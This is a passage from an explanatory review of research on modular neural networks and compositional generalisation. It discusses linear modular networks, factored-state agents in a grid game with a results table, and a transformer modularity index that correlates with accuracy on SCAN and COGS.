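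A modular network can learn the rule only if its modules completely separate the features and the turns from the labels and the memorised behaviours. If a module that produces the turns also receives the labels, it can make the same mistake as the ordinary network. Jarvis and colleagues found similar results with a non-linear network that read handwritten numbers from 0 to 999.

They also describe earlier modular systems whose modules came to depend on each other and worked consistently only alongside the modules they had trained with. Such a system is modular but not compositional, because its parts cannot be reused.

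Jarvis and colleagues present their results as evidence that systematic generalisation requires modular architectures. The proof supports this for linear networks and data sets of this kind, in which every example has its own label, but does not establish it for neural networks in general.

### Factored states and the order of training

A designer can also put the separate parts into the description of the environment and leave the network unchanged. Panayiotou and Simsek did this in their grid game, giving one agent a factored state and another the whole grid. They also varied the training order to find out how much variety the factored-state agent needed. The table shows how well this agent did on random new grids once its performance had stabilised.

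| Training | Moves, compared with an optimal agent | Falls into holes per 900 moves |
|---|---|---|
| Random grids from the start | 3.6 times as many | 24.8 |
| 15 stored grids | 4.5 times as many | 7.8 |
| One grid, with only the holes changing | 6.8 times as many | 5.2 |
| One grid, with only the goal changing | 8.8 times as many | 5.4 |

Changing only the holes or only the goal was enough to prepare the agent for changes to everything at once, but changing only the starting position or the size of the grid was not. This is probably because moving the holes or the goal changes the distances to the goal in the factored state, so the agent could practise responding to many patterns of distances that would recur in new grids.

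The agents could keep learning on the new grids, so these figures reflect some adaptation as well as zero-shot performance. The comparison with the other agent is also weak evidence about robustness to change, because that agent's main problem was learning the game at all. When Panayiotou and Simsek trained it on random grids from the start, it still often failed to reach the goal, even though the training and test grids came from the same source.

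### Success without built-in modules

Plain feedforward networks can also achieve the performance that modular designs aim for. Those trained by Redhardt and colleagues predicted new combinations almost perfectly when their training included enough different ones. A network therefore does not always need built-in modules to handle new combinations, although these networks might have developed some equivalent structure during training.

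In *Circuit Modularity Predicts Compositional Generalization*, Bukkapatnam and Karuturi tested four kinds of transformer for modular structure, including a standard one and one with built-in modules. Their Compositional Modularity Index measures how consistently a network's internal representations respond when one part of the input changes. They estimate it by transferring activity from one run of the network to another and observing the effect. Across the SCAN and COGS benchmarks, the index correlated strongly with accuracy on new combinations (r = 0.94).

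They also proved that if the index is at least M on the training data, the additional drop in performance on new combinations is at most proportional to 1 − M, apart from statistical error. A high index is therefore sufficient for good generalisation, but a network with a low index might still generalise well in some other way.

Despite its name, the index can be high without modular structure. The scheme that represents a phrase by adding its words' vectors has no modules, yet changing a word has a perfectly consistent effect. Replacing "blue" with "red" changes the result by the same amount whether the noun is "sky" or "car". The correlation may therefore be better evidence that compositional structure is useful than that modules are.
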